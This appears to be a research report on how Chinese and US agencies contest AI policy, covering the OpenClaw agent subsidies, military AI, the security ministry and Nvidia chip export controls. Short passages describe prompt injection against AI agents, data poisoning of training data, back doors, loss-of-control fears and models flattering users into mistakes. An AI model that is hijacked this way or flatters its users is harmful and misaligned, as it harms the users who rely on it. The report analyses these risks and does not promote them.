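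If the NDRC does oversee CnAISDA, foreign institutes that deal with the association are dealing with the government's planners. The CAC, which runs the mandatory tests, would learn of those dealings only indirectly. A body under the NDRC is also in a weak position to argue for rules that slow the industry down, although the leaders who care most about growth may be more willing to listen to it.

CnAISDA's influence within China looks modest so far. An industry alliance guided by MIIT had persuaded seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, to sign voluntary safety commitments. CnAISDA reissued them in slightly expanded form in July 2025, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not sign the new version, but doesn't explain why. Still, an association with the state's full authority would probably have got the country's most famous AI developer to sign.

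### OpenClaw in spring 2026

In March 2026, Chinese local governments offered money to people who built businesses on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, just as central agencies were warning that attackers could take it over. OpenClaw, which Chinese users call "Lobster", operates a user's computer and can finish tasks while the user is away.

Shenzhen's Longgang district published the first subsidy plan on 7 March. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six districts in different cities had drafted subsidies within a week, though Beijing and Shanghai stayed out. Fortune (2026) reported that Longgang offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to companies with a single shareholder.

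On 10 March CNCERT warned about OpenClaw. The software needs broad permissions and has weak default settings, so an attacker could gain full control of it, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). CNCERT cited cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The next day MIIT's database of software flaws published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. They advised users to install official updates, keep the agent off the open internet as far as possible and give it no more permissions than it needs.

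Longgang did not change course. On 14 March it held an OpenClaw conference where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed software for visitors for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*.

Central and local government took different approaches to OpenClaw, but they differed less than the headlines suggest. MIIT told people how to run OpenClaw safely and did not tell them to avoid it. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy and suggested that Beijing was quietly allowing local experiments. The strictest step was a reported warning to government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. Meanwhile, Shenzhen Government Online, the city's own website, described a "Government Lobster" running on a government network behind existing cloud security. This is the closest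 the two levels of government came to openly contradicting each other, although such a protected system carries less risk than an official's private download.

Local governments have a financial reason to go further than Beijing would like. Suppose a subsidy brings a district 2 million yuan of new business but creates a 20% chance of a security breach costing 30 million yuan across the country. If a tenth of the damage falls on the district, its expected loss is 0.6 million yuan, so it still gains from the subsidy. The expected loss for the whole country is 6 million yuan, three times the district's gain. District officials can therefore agree with CNCERT about the danger and still have reason to ignore its advice.

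Local officials also have career reasons to promote AI. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia (in a report republished by KrASIA) that her city would soon have OpenClaw policies too, though the province had little foundation for an AI industry. She said one had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her city had promoted DeepSeek's models the year before and had since mostly switched to ByteDance's.

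Tencent, Huawei and other companies launched versions of the agent that use Chinese models and process data on domestic servers or on the user's own machine. This addresses the worry about data leaving the country, but not CNCERT's point about permissions, because an agent that controls a computer is dangerous if an attacker takes it over, whichever model it uses.

On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued national guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The CAC listed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions among the risks, as Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) reports. The guidelines also serve Beijing's goal of a 70% adoption rate for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines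 to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). A district that subsidises agents can therefore claim to be carrying out national policy. If the districts' final plans were smaller than their drafts, or required the precautions that MIIT recommended, that would be good evidence of central control.

The CAC published a strict draft of the 2023 measures alone, and the other agencies joined later. All three agencies behind the May 2026 guidelines signed from the start, so they settled any disagreements before outsiders saw a text. The comparison is not exact, because the 2023 measures are binding and the guidelines mainly set a direction. But if the NDRC's coordination now works well, outsiders will lose the public drafts that give them their best view of splits inside the Chinese government.

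### The missing AI law

In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing a general law on AI for the legislature. The CAC's rules each cover one use of the technology, such as recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and scholars expected the law to bring them together. The government then delayed the law. Singer and Sheehan link the delay to Beijing's turn towards growth after ChatGPT, when it preferred to adjust its existing rules step by step.

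Officials have recently sounded more eager to legislate on AI, though to differing degrees. In March 2026 the head of the legislature's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council's 2026 legislative plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, goes further and refers to accelerating "comprehensive legislation". On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said his agency was speeding up the work, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* (in Vietnamese).

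The difference between "research" and "accelerate" more likely reflects the order of lawmaking than a split between the legislature and the cabinet, since the State Council has to prepare a draft before the legislators can pass it. Rivalry between agencies may still have slowed the law. A general law would probably have to settle which agency is in charge of AI, which current rules leave open. The NDRC's role as coordinator has no public legal basis, so it may have the most to gain from a law that provides one. However, there is no direct evidence that any agency has blocked the law, and the turn towards growth is enough to explain the delay.

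### A division of labour under one party line

Most of these differences can also be read as a division of labour. The party asks for both development and security. The planners and local governments work on development, the CAC works on security, and the leadership decides how much weight to give each. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the agent guidelines as a familiar approach of speeding up development and strengthening security together.

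The order of signatures gives this reading some support. An agency's place evidently depends partly on the subject, so its place on one document is weak evidence of its general standing. The NDRC signed second on the 2023 measures, which looked like a sign of rising influence, but it came third, after MIIT and the CAC, on MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). On the document about agents four months later, the order was CAC, NDRC, MIIT.

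Individual agencies also hold both positions. MIIT promotes AI in factories and warns about OpenClaw. In the same November speech, the NDRC's Wang announced safety standards for the whole life of a model, said that developers must disclose incidents and security flaws, and promised transition periods and room for experiments. The safety measures suggest that he cares about more than growth.

Wang also promised continued support for open AI models, while the Commerce Ministry has proposed limits on exporting the most powerful ones. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the limits would cover models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. The two positions seem compatible because the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and would simplify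 licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi finds it unclear whether earlier talk of such limits came from worry about the models' behaviour or about losing Chinese know-how.

Division of labour is a less convincing explanation where authority moved from one body to another, as it did over ethics reviews and data, or where several bodies wanted the same thing, as with the safety institute. Xi directed the crackdown on private tutoring in detail, but Sheehan's 2023 paper found no sign that he had done the same with the AI rules, which left the ministries room to argue.

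The next binding rule that the CAC drafts will help show which of the two readings is right. If the CAC's job is to propose the strictest version and let the planners soften it, the draft should be about as harsh as the April 2023 draft, and the final text much milder. If the NDRC has gained real influence over the CAC, the first draft should already be mild.

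## China: the military, the security services and the diplomats

The CAC, the NDRC and other civilian agencies bargain over one another's drafts, but none can give orders to the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), not to the State Council. The foreign ministry (MFA), which presents China's position on military AI abroad, is part of the State Council. Both chains of command lead to Xi Jinping, who heads the party and chairs the CMC. The defence ministry commands no troops and mainly deals with foreign militaries and the press.

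China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services for the Chinese public, so they do not apply to a model that a PLA unit runs for its own staff.

### How the PLA finds commercial AI

The CMC's science and technology commission looks for useful inventions in the civilian economy. In 2018 it set up a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen, a centre of China's technology industry, and it later added groups in other cities. *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) compares them to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The groups study new products, ask companies for solutions that they can usually deliver within six to twelve months, and arrange demonstrations for military users. CMC staff and Shenzhen city officials worked together in the first group, according to The Diplomat (2020). The military can therefore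 reach local companies without going through the ministries in Beijing.

It is less clear how closely the groups follow frontier models. De La Bruyère found 57 requests for technology. Nine concerned aerial drones and three concerned underwater drones, but few were for advanced algorithms. She suggests that such requests may be secret, may take too long for a rapid programme, or may have been a lower priority. Her data also predate ChatGPT. The Asia Society finds that the groups seem to have kept working through the recent purges of the officer corps. Liu Guozhi, who led their parent commission until 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members in March 2026.

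Ordinary procurement is a much larger channel. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how the PLA draws on civilian AI. Their data covered 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024, shared among 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*.

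The Chinese military's reports to Xi on foreign AI are secret, but its researchers' publications give a clue to their contents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study by Xiao of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If the secret reports take the same view, Xi is hearing that American companies and the American government act as one, which the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic contradicts.

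### What PLA authors want from AI

PLA planners divide modernisation into three stages (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mechanisation gives the forces modern weapons. Informatisation connects the weapons and collects their data. "Intelligentisation" uses AI to sort the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. A navy, for example, would first build modern destroyers, then link their radars, and then use AI to pick out the most urgent threat from thousands of radar tracks.

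In 2020 Xi named these stages as the path to a world-class military by mid-century. In March 2026 a military spokesman listed intelligentisation among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, Guo (2026) reports in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*. One military expert told Guo that this last stage had only just begun.

Wang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Many were about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Their writers hope that AI will make these steps faster and cheaper and let the PLA attack more targets at once. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at a PLA university, wrote that the aim was to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

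The PLA's purchases show that it is acting on these ideas. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast world events from news and social media. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA seems to be experimenting widely. The data exclude classified purchases, which may be more advanced.

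### What they doubt

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) is the fullest study of Chinese doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the authors he cites thought that AI and related technologies could encourage first strikes and arms races and make a war harder to contain. Some wrote that commanders could not tell why a model had recommended an action, or that people might lose control of AI systems. Others worried about data. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data for training, and authors from a naval academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper.

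These articles are limited evidence of military opinion. Bresnick chose the 59 because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. PLA affiliates wrote only 20, and most of the others came from the defence industry or civilian universities. Bresnick makes no claim about how influential the writers were. Most of the writers seem to have wanted China to develop the technology anyway, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of defeating a strong opponent.

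Wang and colleagues found some of the same practical worries in the later articles, including scarce data, officers who know little about AI, and software with hidden back doors. But they found little about escalation or AI acting beyond human control. PLA authors may have become less worried after 2022, or censors may have become stricter. The difference may also come from the choice of texts, because the RAND study used only journals with PLA links, while many of Bresnick's authors were civilians. Sorting his 59 articles by the author's employer would help to separate these explanations. If the PLA affiliates who wrote 20 of them worried about escalation as much as the other authors did, the difference between the studies probably reflects a real change in what the military publishes.

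Fear of losing control of AI still appears in Chinese military writing. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human intelligence. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war game. He and Rong asked whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. They also wrote that a military would lose much of its power to deter if it did not let AGI decide when to fire, but that giving AGI this decision would let a machine decide who lives. They still wanted the PLA to study the technology closely and prepare for an enemy's surprise attack using AGI. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing.

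PLA Daily more often discusses control of AI in terms of who gives the final order. One article said commanders should make final decisions because AI cannot take responsibility for them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In June 2026 the newspaper warned that models may endorse users' mistakes to please them, Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. Such agreement would be dangerous in a headquarters where junior officers already hesitate to contradict the commander.

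Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to count PLA Daily articles that gave human commanders the final say over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. If the share giving commanders the final say had stayed the same, there would have been about 117 in 2025. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from the newspaper writing more about AI, and the rest from greater emphasis on commanders.

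### Whether Xi and his officers disagree

Lim sees a tension between this message and Xi's conduct. By early 2026 Xi had removed five of the six members he appointed to the CMC in 2022, leaving only himself and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Meanwhile, according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA was buying AI systems that advise commanders, which it sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers who insist that AI cannot replace experienced commanders may therefore be trying to protect their own positions from both AI and the purges.

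There are good reasons to doubt that this is a split. PLA Daily is the CMC's own newspaper and prints nothing without authorisation, and Xi chairs the CMC. He also has reason to want human commanders, since he can punish a disobedient general but not an algorithm. The purchases do not clearly contradict the newspaper either, because a system that only advises leaves the decision to the officer.

PLA Daily often discusses poor training data, and it also discusses officers who falsify reports. But Lim found no article suggesting that frightened officers might feed false readiness reports into military AI. Such an article would blame Xi's purges for the problem. This is Lim's most useful finding for judging other Chinese texts, because officers may have noticed the danger but be unable to write about it. A disagreement between the PLA and the diplomats might go unmentioned for the same reason.

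### What the diplomats say abroad

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In it, China asked governments, especially those of the major powers, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China also warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

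In 2018 China's diplomats told the same treaty talks that the autonomous weapons of concern were those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects and can learn beyond what people expect. A drone swarm that picks its own targets but returns when an operator calls it back would not meet this description. A ban on weapons defined so narrowly would restrict the PLA very little. The diplomats may therefore have cleared the wording with the military, though no public record shows that they did.

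China has been less consistent at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States backed the final declaration.

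Objections from the PLA could explain why China supported the first REAIM text but not the second, from Seoul. Other possible reasons are that Beijing prefers to negotiate at the United Nations and that American allies started the REAIM process. The Seoul text's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons was probably not the obstacle, because Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima two months later.

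In November 2025 the State Council's information office published the first white paper on arms control in two decades (Morris 2025, *PLA Watch*). It repeated the call for caution and human control. Because the State Council issued it, the paper is better evidence of agreed national policy than one diplomat's speech, but it does not show how much the PLA contributed.

The MFA also relies on outside experts for much of its knowledge of AI. The Asia Society points to an institute at Tsinghua University led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the institute's honorary dean. The ministry can therefore consult people who have studied loss of control over AI for years, but it cannot make the PLA follow their advice.

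### Conflicting texts or different audiences

The diplomats' papers and the PLA's writing differ more on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | Chinese diplomats abroad | PLA authors at home | Source for PLA view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People must control weapons | Commanders make the final decision | The Star; Lim |
| Military advantage | No country should seek absolute advantage through AI | AI should create a "generational gap" with developed countries' forces | Wang and colleagues |
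| Escalation | AI may cause miscalculation and escalate conflicts | Little attention in 2024 and 2025, with exceptions such as Rong and Hu | Wang and colleagues; *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* |

China's military and diplomats largely agree on human control of military AI, at least when addressing foreigners. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, said people should lead military uses of AI and warned against leaving life-and-death judgements to algorithms. He was responding to reports that the US military used AI without restrictions.

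The clearest conflict is over military advantage. Fu Wanjuan's talk of a new generational gap with developed countries' forces sounds like overtaking them, even though a Chinese official could say that the PLA is only catching up with the United States and not seeking absolute advantage. But Fu is only one professor, and an academic who wants funding for military AI has reason to promise a lot.

Different audiences can explain most of this. Diplomats write to persuade foreign governments, above all the United States, to accept limits, while PLA authors write to persuade officers to adopt the technology. One leader could easily want both. If Xi wants China to build military AI while its rivals hold back, he would tell his diplomats to call for restraint and his generals to move quickly. The texts are therefore compatible with the unitary-actor assumption.

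The MFA's promises and the PLA's actions would be much harder to reconcile if the MFA accepted a specific limit and the PLA then ignored it. For example, if China agreed that a person must approve every lethal strike and the PLA then ordered drones that attack without approval, it would mean that either the leadership had never meant to keep the agreement or the two institutions were following different policies. China's existing promises are too vague for such a test.

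### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, used to say almost nothing in public. It opened an account on the messaging service WeChat in August 2023 and has since warned ordinary users about AI several times. In August 2025 it described data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in a model's training data, and said even a tiny share of false text could make the model's answers more harmful.

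The MSS's public warnings mostly concern leaked secrets, false information and hostile interference, as expected from an agency that hunts foreign spies. They overlap with the CAC's concern about political content but are much narrower than its recent work on extreme risks. The MSS may worry about loss of control in private, but its public posts are a poor guide to this because they are meant to make citizens more careful.

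The ministry also helps test models for cyber weaknesses, according to Sheehan's survey of the Chinese agencies. It has relevant experience because one of its centres runs a national database of software flaws. But like the NSA, the MSS breaks into foreign networks. If a model finds a new flaw in widely used software during a test, officials have to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the flaw for an attack. The CAC would probably want the flaw fixed, since it is responsible for the safety of Chinese networks. Disagreements over such cases are plausible, but none has become public.

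The Asia Society finds that China's technical institutions seem to lack the police links they would need to test models under classified conditions. This is another case of the gap between expertise and authority, which in Washington preceded an open fight between CAISI and security officials. No one outside the Chinese government knows whether the MSS and the civilian laboratories have had a similar fight, or whether the MSS runs its own tests in secret.

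### The 2007 and 2011 cases

Analysts who think the PLA acts without the diplomats' knowledge usually cite two older events unrelated to AI. In one, on 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Foreign governments asked for an explanation, but the MFA did not confirm the test until 23 January. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the PLA had probably acted without consulting other important parts of the government, including the MFA.

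Exactly four years later, the J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to improve military relations. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about it and later said the civilians in the room had seemed surprised. Hu told him the flight had nothing to do with his visit.

Secrecy is the main alternative explanation. Hu chaired the CMC in both years, and it is hard to believe that officers destroyed a satellite without his having at least approved the programme. A leader who wants to hide a weapon has good reason not to tell his foreign ministry, whose officials regularly talk to foreigners. If Hu did this, the diplomats were silent in 2007 because he had chosen not to tell them. The J-20 was hardly a secret, because photographs of it on a runway had been on Chinese websites for weeks. Hu and his aides may have known about the aircraft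 but not the date of the flight.

The 2007 test and the 2011 flight would show the military acting on its own authority only if the country's leader did not know about them in advance. The evidence that he did not know is stronger for the flight, but it consists mainly of how people looked in a meeting. It is more likely that the diplomats did not know in either case, which would show that information did not pass from the military chain of command to the civilian one. But the diplomats might not have opposed the test or the flight if they had known, so neither event proves a disagreement over policy.

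Xi has since made it more dangerous for generals to act alone. He reorganised the armed forces from 2015 and has concentrated authority in the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). But with only two members left, the CMC has fewer senior people who could notice a problem and warn him or the diplomats. Lim thinks authority may now run through Xi and his personal staff. If so, a matter they miss may not reach anyone else who can coordinate the military with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

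A surprise over AI would also be harder to detect than the earlier ones. Radar stations around the world could track the debris from the satellite, and people near the airfield could photograph the J-20. But a PLA unit might only have to change a setting for its drones to attack automatically instead of asking an operator's permission. Chinese diplomats could keep promising human control, and neither they nor foreign governments would know that the promise was being broken.

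### How little direct evidence there is

No published draft, order or leaked memo shows the PLA, the MSS and the MFA taking different sides on an AI decision. None of them is known to have gained authority from another, as the NDRC did from the CAC. The case for a split rests on organisation charts, differences between texts written for different readers, and two events from before Xi took power. The charts are good evidence that the military and the diplomats could fail to inform each other, but the evidence that they want different AI policies is very weak.

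The case for unity is not strong either. Both sides agree on human control, but they describe it in general terms, and officers who disagreed with Xi's policy could not say so in PLA Daily.

Procurement records could be a better test, since outsiders can compare what the PLA orders with what the diplomats promise. However, Probasco and colleagues say the requests they studied are no longer accessible online.

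## Export controls: disputes over competition in both capitals

Outsiders can see more of the arguments over AI chips than of those over military AI, because a Chinese company can now buy an Nvidia chip only if Washington approves the sale and Beijing approves the purchase.

A US company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau asks the State, Energy and Defense departments for their views, and they have 30 days to reply, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. If they disagree, a committee that Commerce chairs decides. A department can appeal the decision to higher committees, which vote by majority, and finally to the president. A separate committee of the same four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, maintains the Entity List of foreign companies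 that need a licence to receive American technology, and can add a company by majority vote. But Commerce publishes the rules, so it can delay the result even after losing a vote.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to comply with export limits that the Biden administration had tightened in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and sales stopped. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, although that risk had not fallen since April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to talks about Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

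Beijing then turned against the chip. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "back doors", hidden functions that could let someone track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied this. Over the following months officials discouraged China's largest technology companies from using the H20 and banned some purchases. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at Chinese ports. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s that quarter, less than 0.1% of its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*

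### The H200

In December 2025, Trump went much further by deciding to allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Until then, Commerce's default had been to refuse licences for such chips. Under a January 2026 rule, it reviews applications case by case.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for exporting the chips to China. The chips must pass independent tests in the United States, where they also incur a 25% tariff, and buyers must follow screening procedures. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of chips the maker ships to American customers for domestic use.

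Sacks, who was still Trump's AI adviser, led the argument for selling. He thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give Chinese companies a reason to build their own. When Alibaba spends money on Nvidia chips, Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, has less to spend on improving its designs. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

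Chris McGuire, who worked for Biden's National Security Council, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". He told Reuters he could not imagine how Commerce, State, Energy and Defense could certify that the sales served national security. The three reviewing departments have not published their answers.

The two sides disagree partly about how soon AI could give one country a decisive lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden controls to officials who thought artificial general intelligence might come soon and that whoever built it first could dominate for good. On that view, delaying China even briefly is worth billions in lost sales. Several of Trump's advisers doubted such a system was near, so market share mattered more to them.

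They also disagree about whether H200s would replace Chinese chips or add to them. Suppose a Chinese company needs 100,000 chips and Huawei can supply only 60,000. Selling the company 40,000 H200s would take no sales from Huawei and would give China more computing power. Sacks's argument works only if the company would otherwise have bought more from Huawei. Prices suggest that chips are scarce, which favours McGuire for now. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. However, Chinese planners have restricted H200 imports partly to protect their own chipmakers, so they seem to share Sacks's belief that American chips would hurt Huawei.

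### Commerce against the other departments

In 2026 the dispute in Washington centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company says it complies with American export law. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed. He added that Commerce "has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, in La Nación). State, Defense and the Treasury could formally have outvoted Commerce on the Entity List committee, but it is not publicly known whether the committee voted.

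Bessent's remarks are unusually good evidence of a split because a cabinet secretary blamed a colleague under his own name. He also said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", which is puzzling because Trump himself had approved the H200, a chip above the H100.

The fuller account, by Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, relies on six unnamed sources. It reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. In November, Lutnick warned in the Oval Office that the action would start a trade war with China. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent, Hegseth and the others. Trump then told them to go ahead. Once outside, Lutnick offered to "develop some options". Nothing had happened six days later. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

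If this account is right, one department held up a decision the president had made three times. But Lutnick may have been following Trump's real wishes. One of the sources said Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone and changed his mind. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions in his administration shortly before a summit with Xi on 19 November, he replied that you would not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The delay was probably Trump's choice of timing if Commerce acts against Megaspeed once the year's summits are over, and probably Lutnick's if the department keeps finding reasons to wait.

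On 15 November, four days before the summit, the bureau issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips can instead rent time on them from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rule places obligations on both the chips' suppliers and the data centres that own them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power.

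The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of the split between agencies. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule. The document still went out in Kessler's name, so Commerce kept its legal authority over chip exports but, by its own account, lost control of the rule's contents.

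The Pentagon favored stricter export controls than the Commerce Department in 2026, but military bodies may not always do so. In January 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had objected to a Commerce plan to cut off more supplies to Huawei, arguing that American chipmakers would lose revenue they needed for research. If the report is right, the two departments' positions were then the reverse of those in 2026. The report relied on unnamed people, so it is weak evidence for any general claim about the Pentagon.

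Members of Congress from both parties have joined the critics of Commerce. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reports that in November the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon links to China's military. Lutnick withdrew from a Senate hearing on the subject, and the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear. About an hour later, on 1 December, the White House said Lutnick would testify. The Business Times' *Senator says US Commerce Secretary Lutnick will not testify on Nvidia* reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has joined Republicans in asking why Commerce took so long to restrict remote access. Bessent and his allies therefore had support outside the executive branch.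 Bendor and Hammond consider such support one of the main reasons a president has to bargain with his own officials.

### How many chips arrived

Commerce approved far more H200s than China received. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then grew, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, about 2% of its revenue. That figure covers the H200 and other chips of the same generation.

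By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters in a story carried by CNA, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure, which would come to $4,000 per stored chip, a small fraction of the market price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales, or the sources' number is too high.

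Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt in H200 shipments to China on 17 November without giving a reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he does not believe she was an agent, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The scandal may have made Nvidia more cautious, but deliveries were already low before it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

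### What Beijing's agencies and companies wanted

The CAC raised security concerns when it questioned Nvidia about back doors, while the NDRC and MIIT were more concerned with self-sufficiency. In December 2025 the latter two agencies asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, which relays The Information. Officials also considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to their H200s, as Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports.

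The companies argued that they needed the computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about buying the H200 within days of Trump's announcement. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud, told Reuters that training the leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards". Reuters also reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that entities affiliated with China's military, along with elite universities, had tried to get H200s through unofficial channels. The military-linked buyers evidently cared more about computing power than about buying Chinese chips, though this does not show that the PLA lobbied for imports.

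In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. This gave each side part of what it wanted, because Chinese chips lag furthest behind in training and can do more of the inference. The policy is harder to square with the CAC's warning, since a back door would be just as dangerous in a chip that trains a company's best model. Either the CAC had concluded that the chips were safe, or security was never the main reason for the restrictions.

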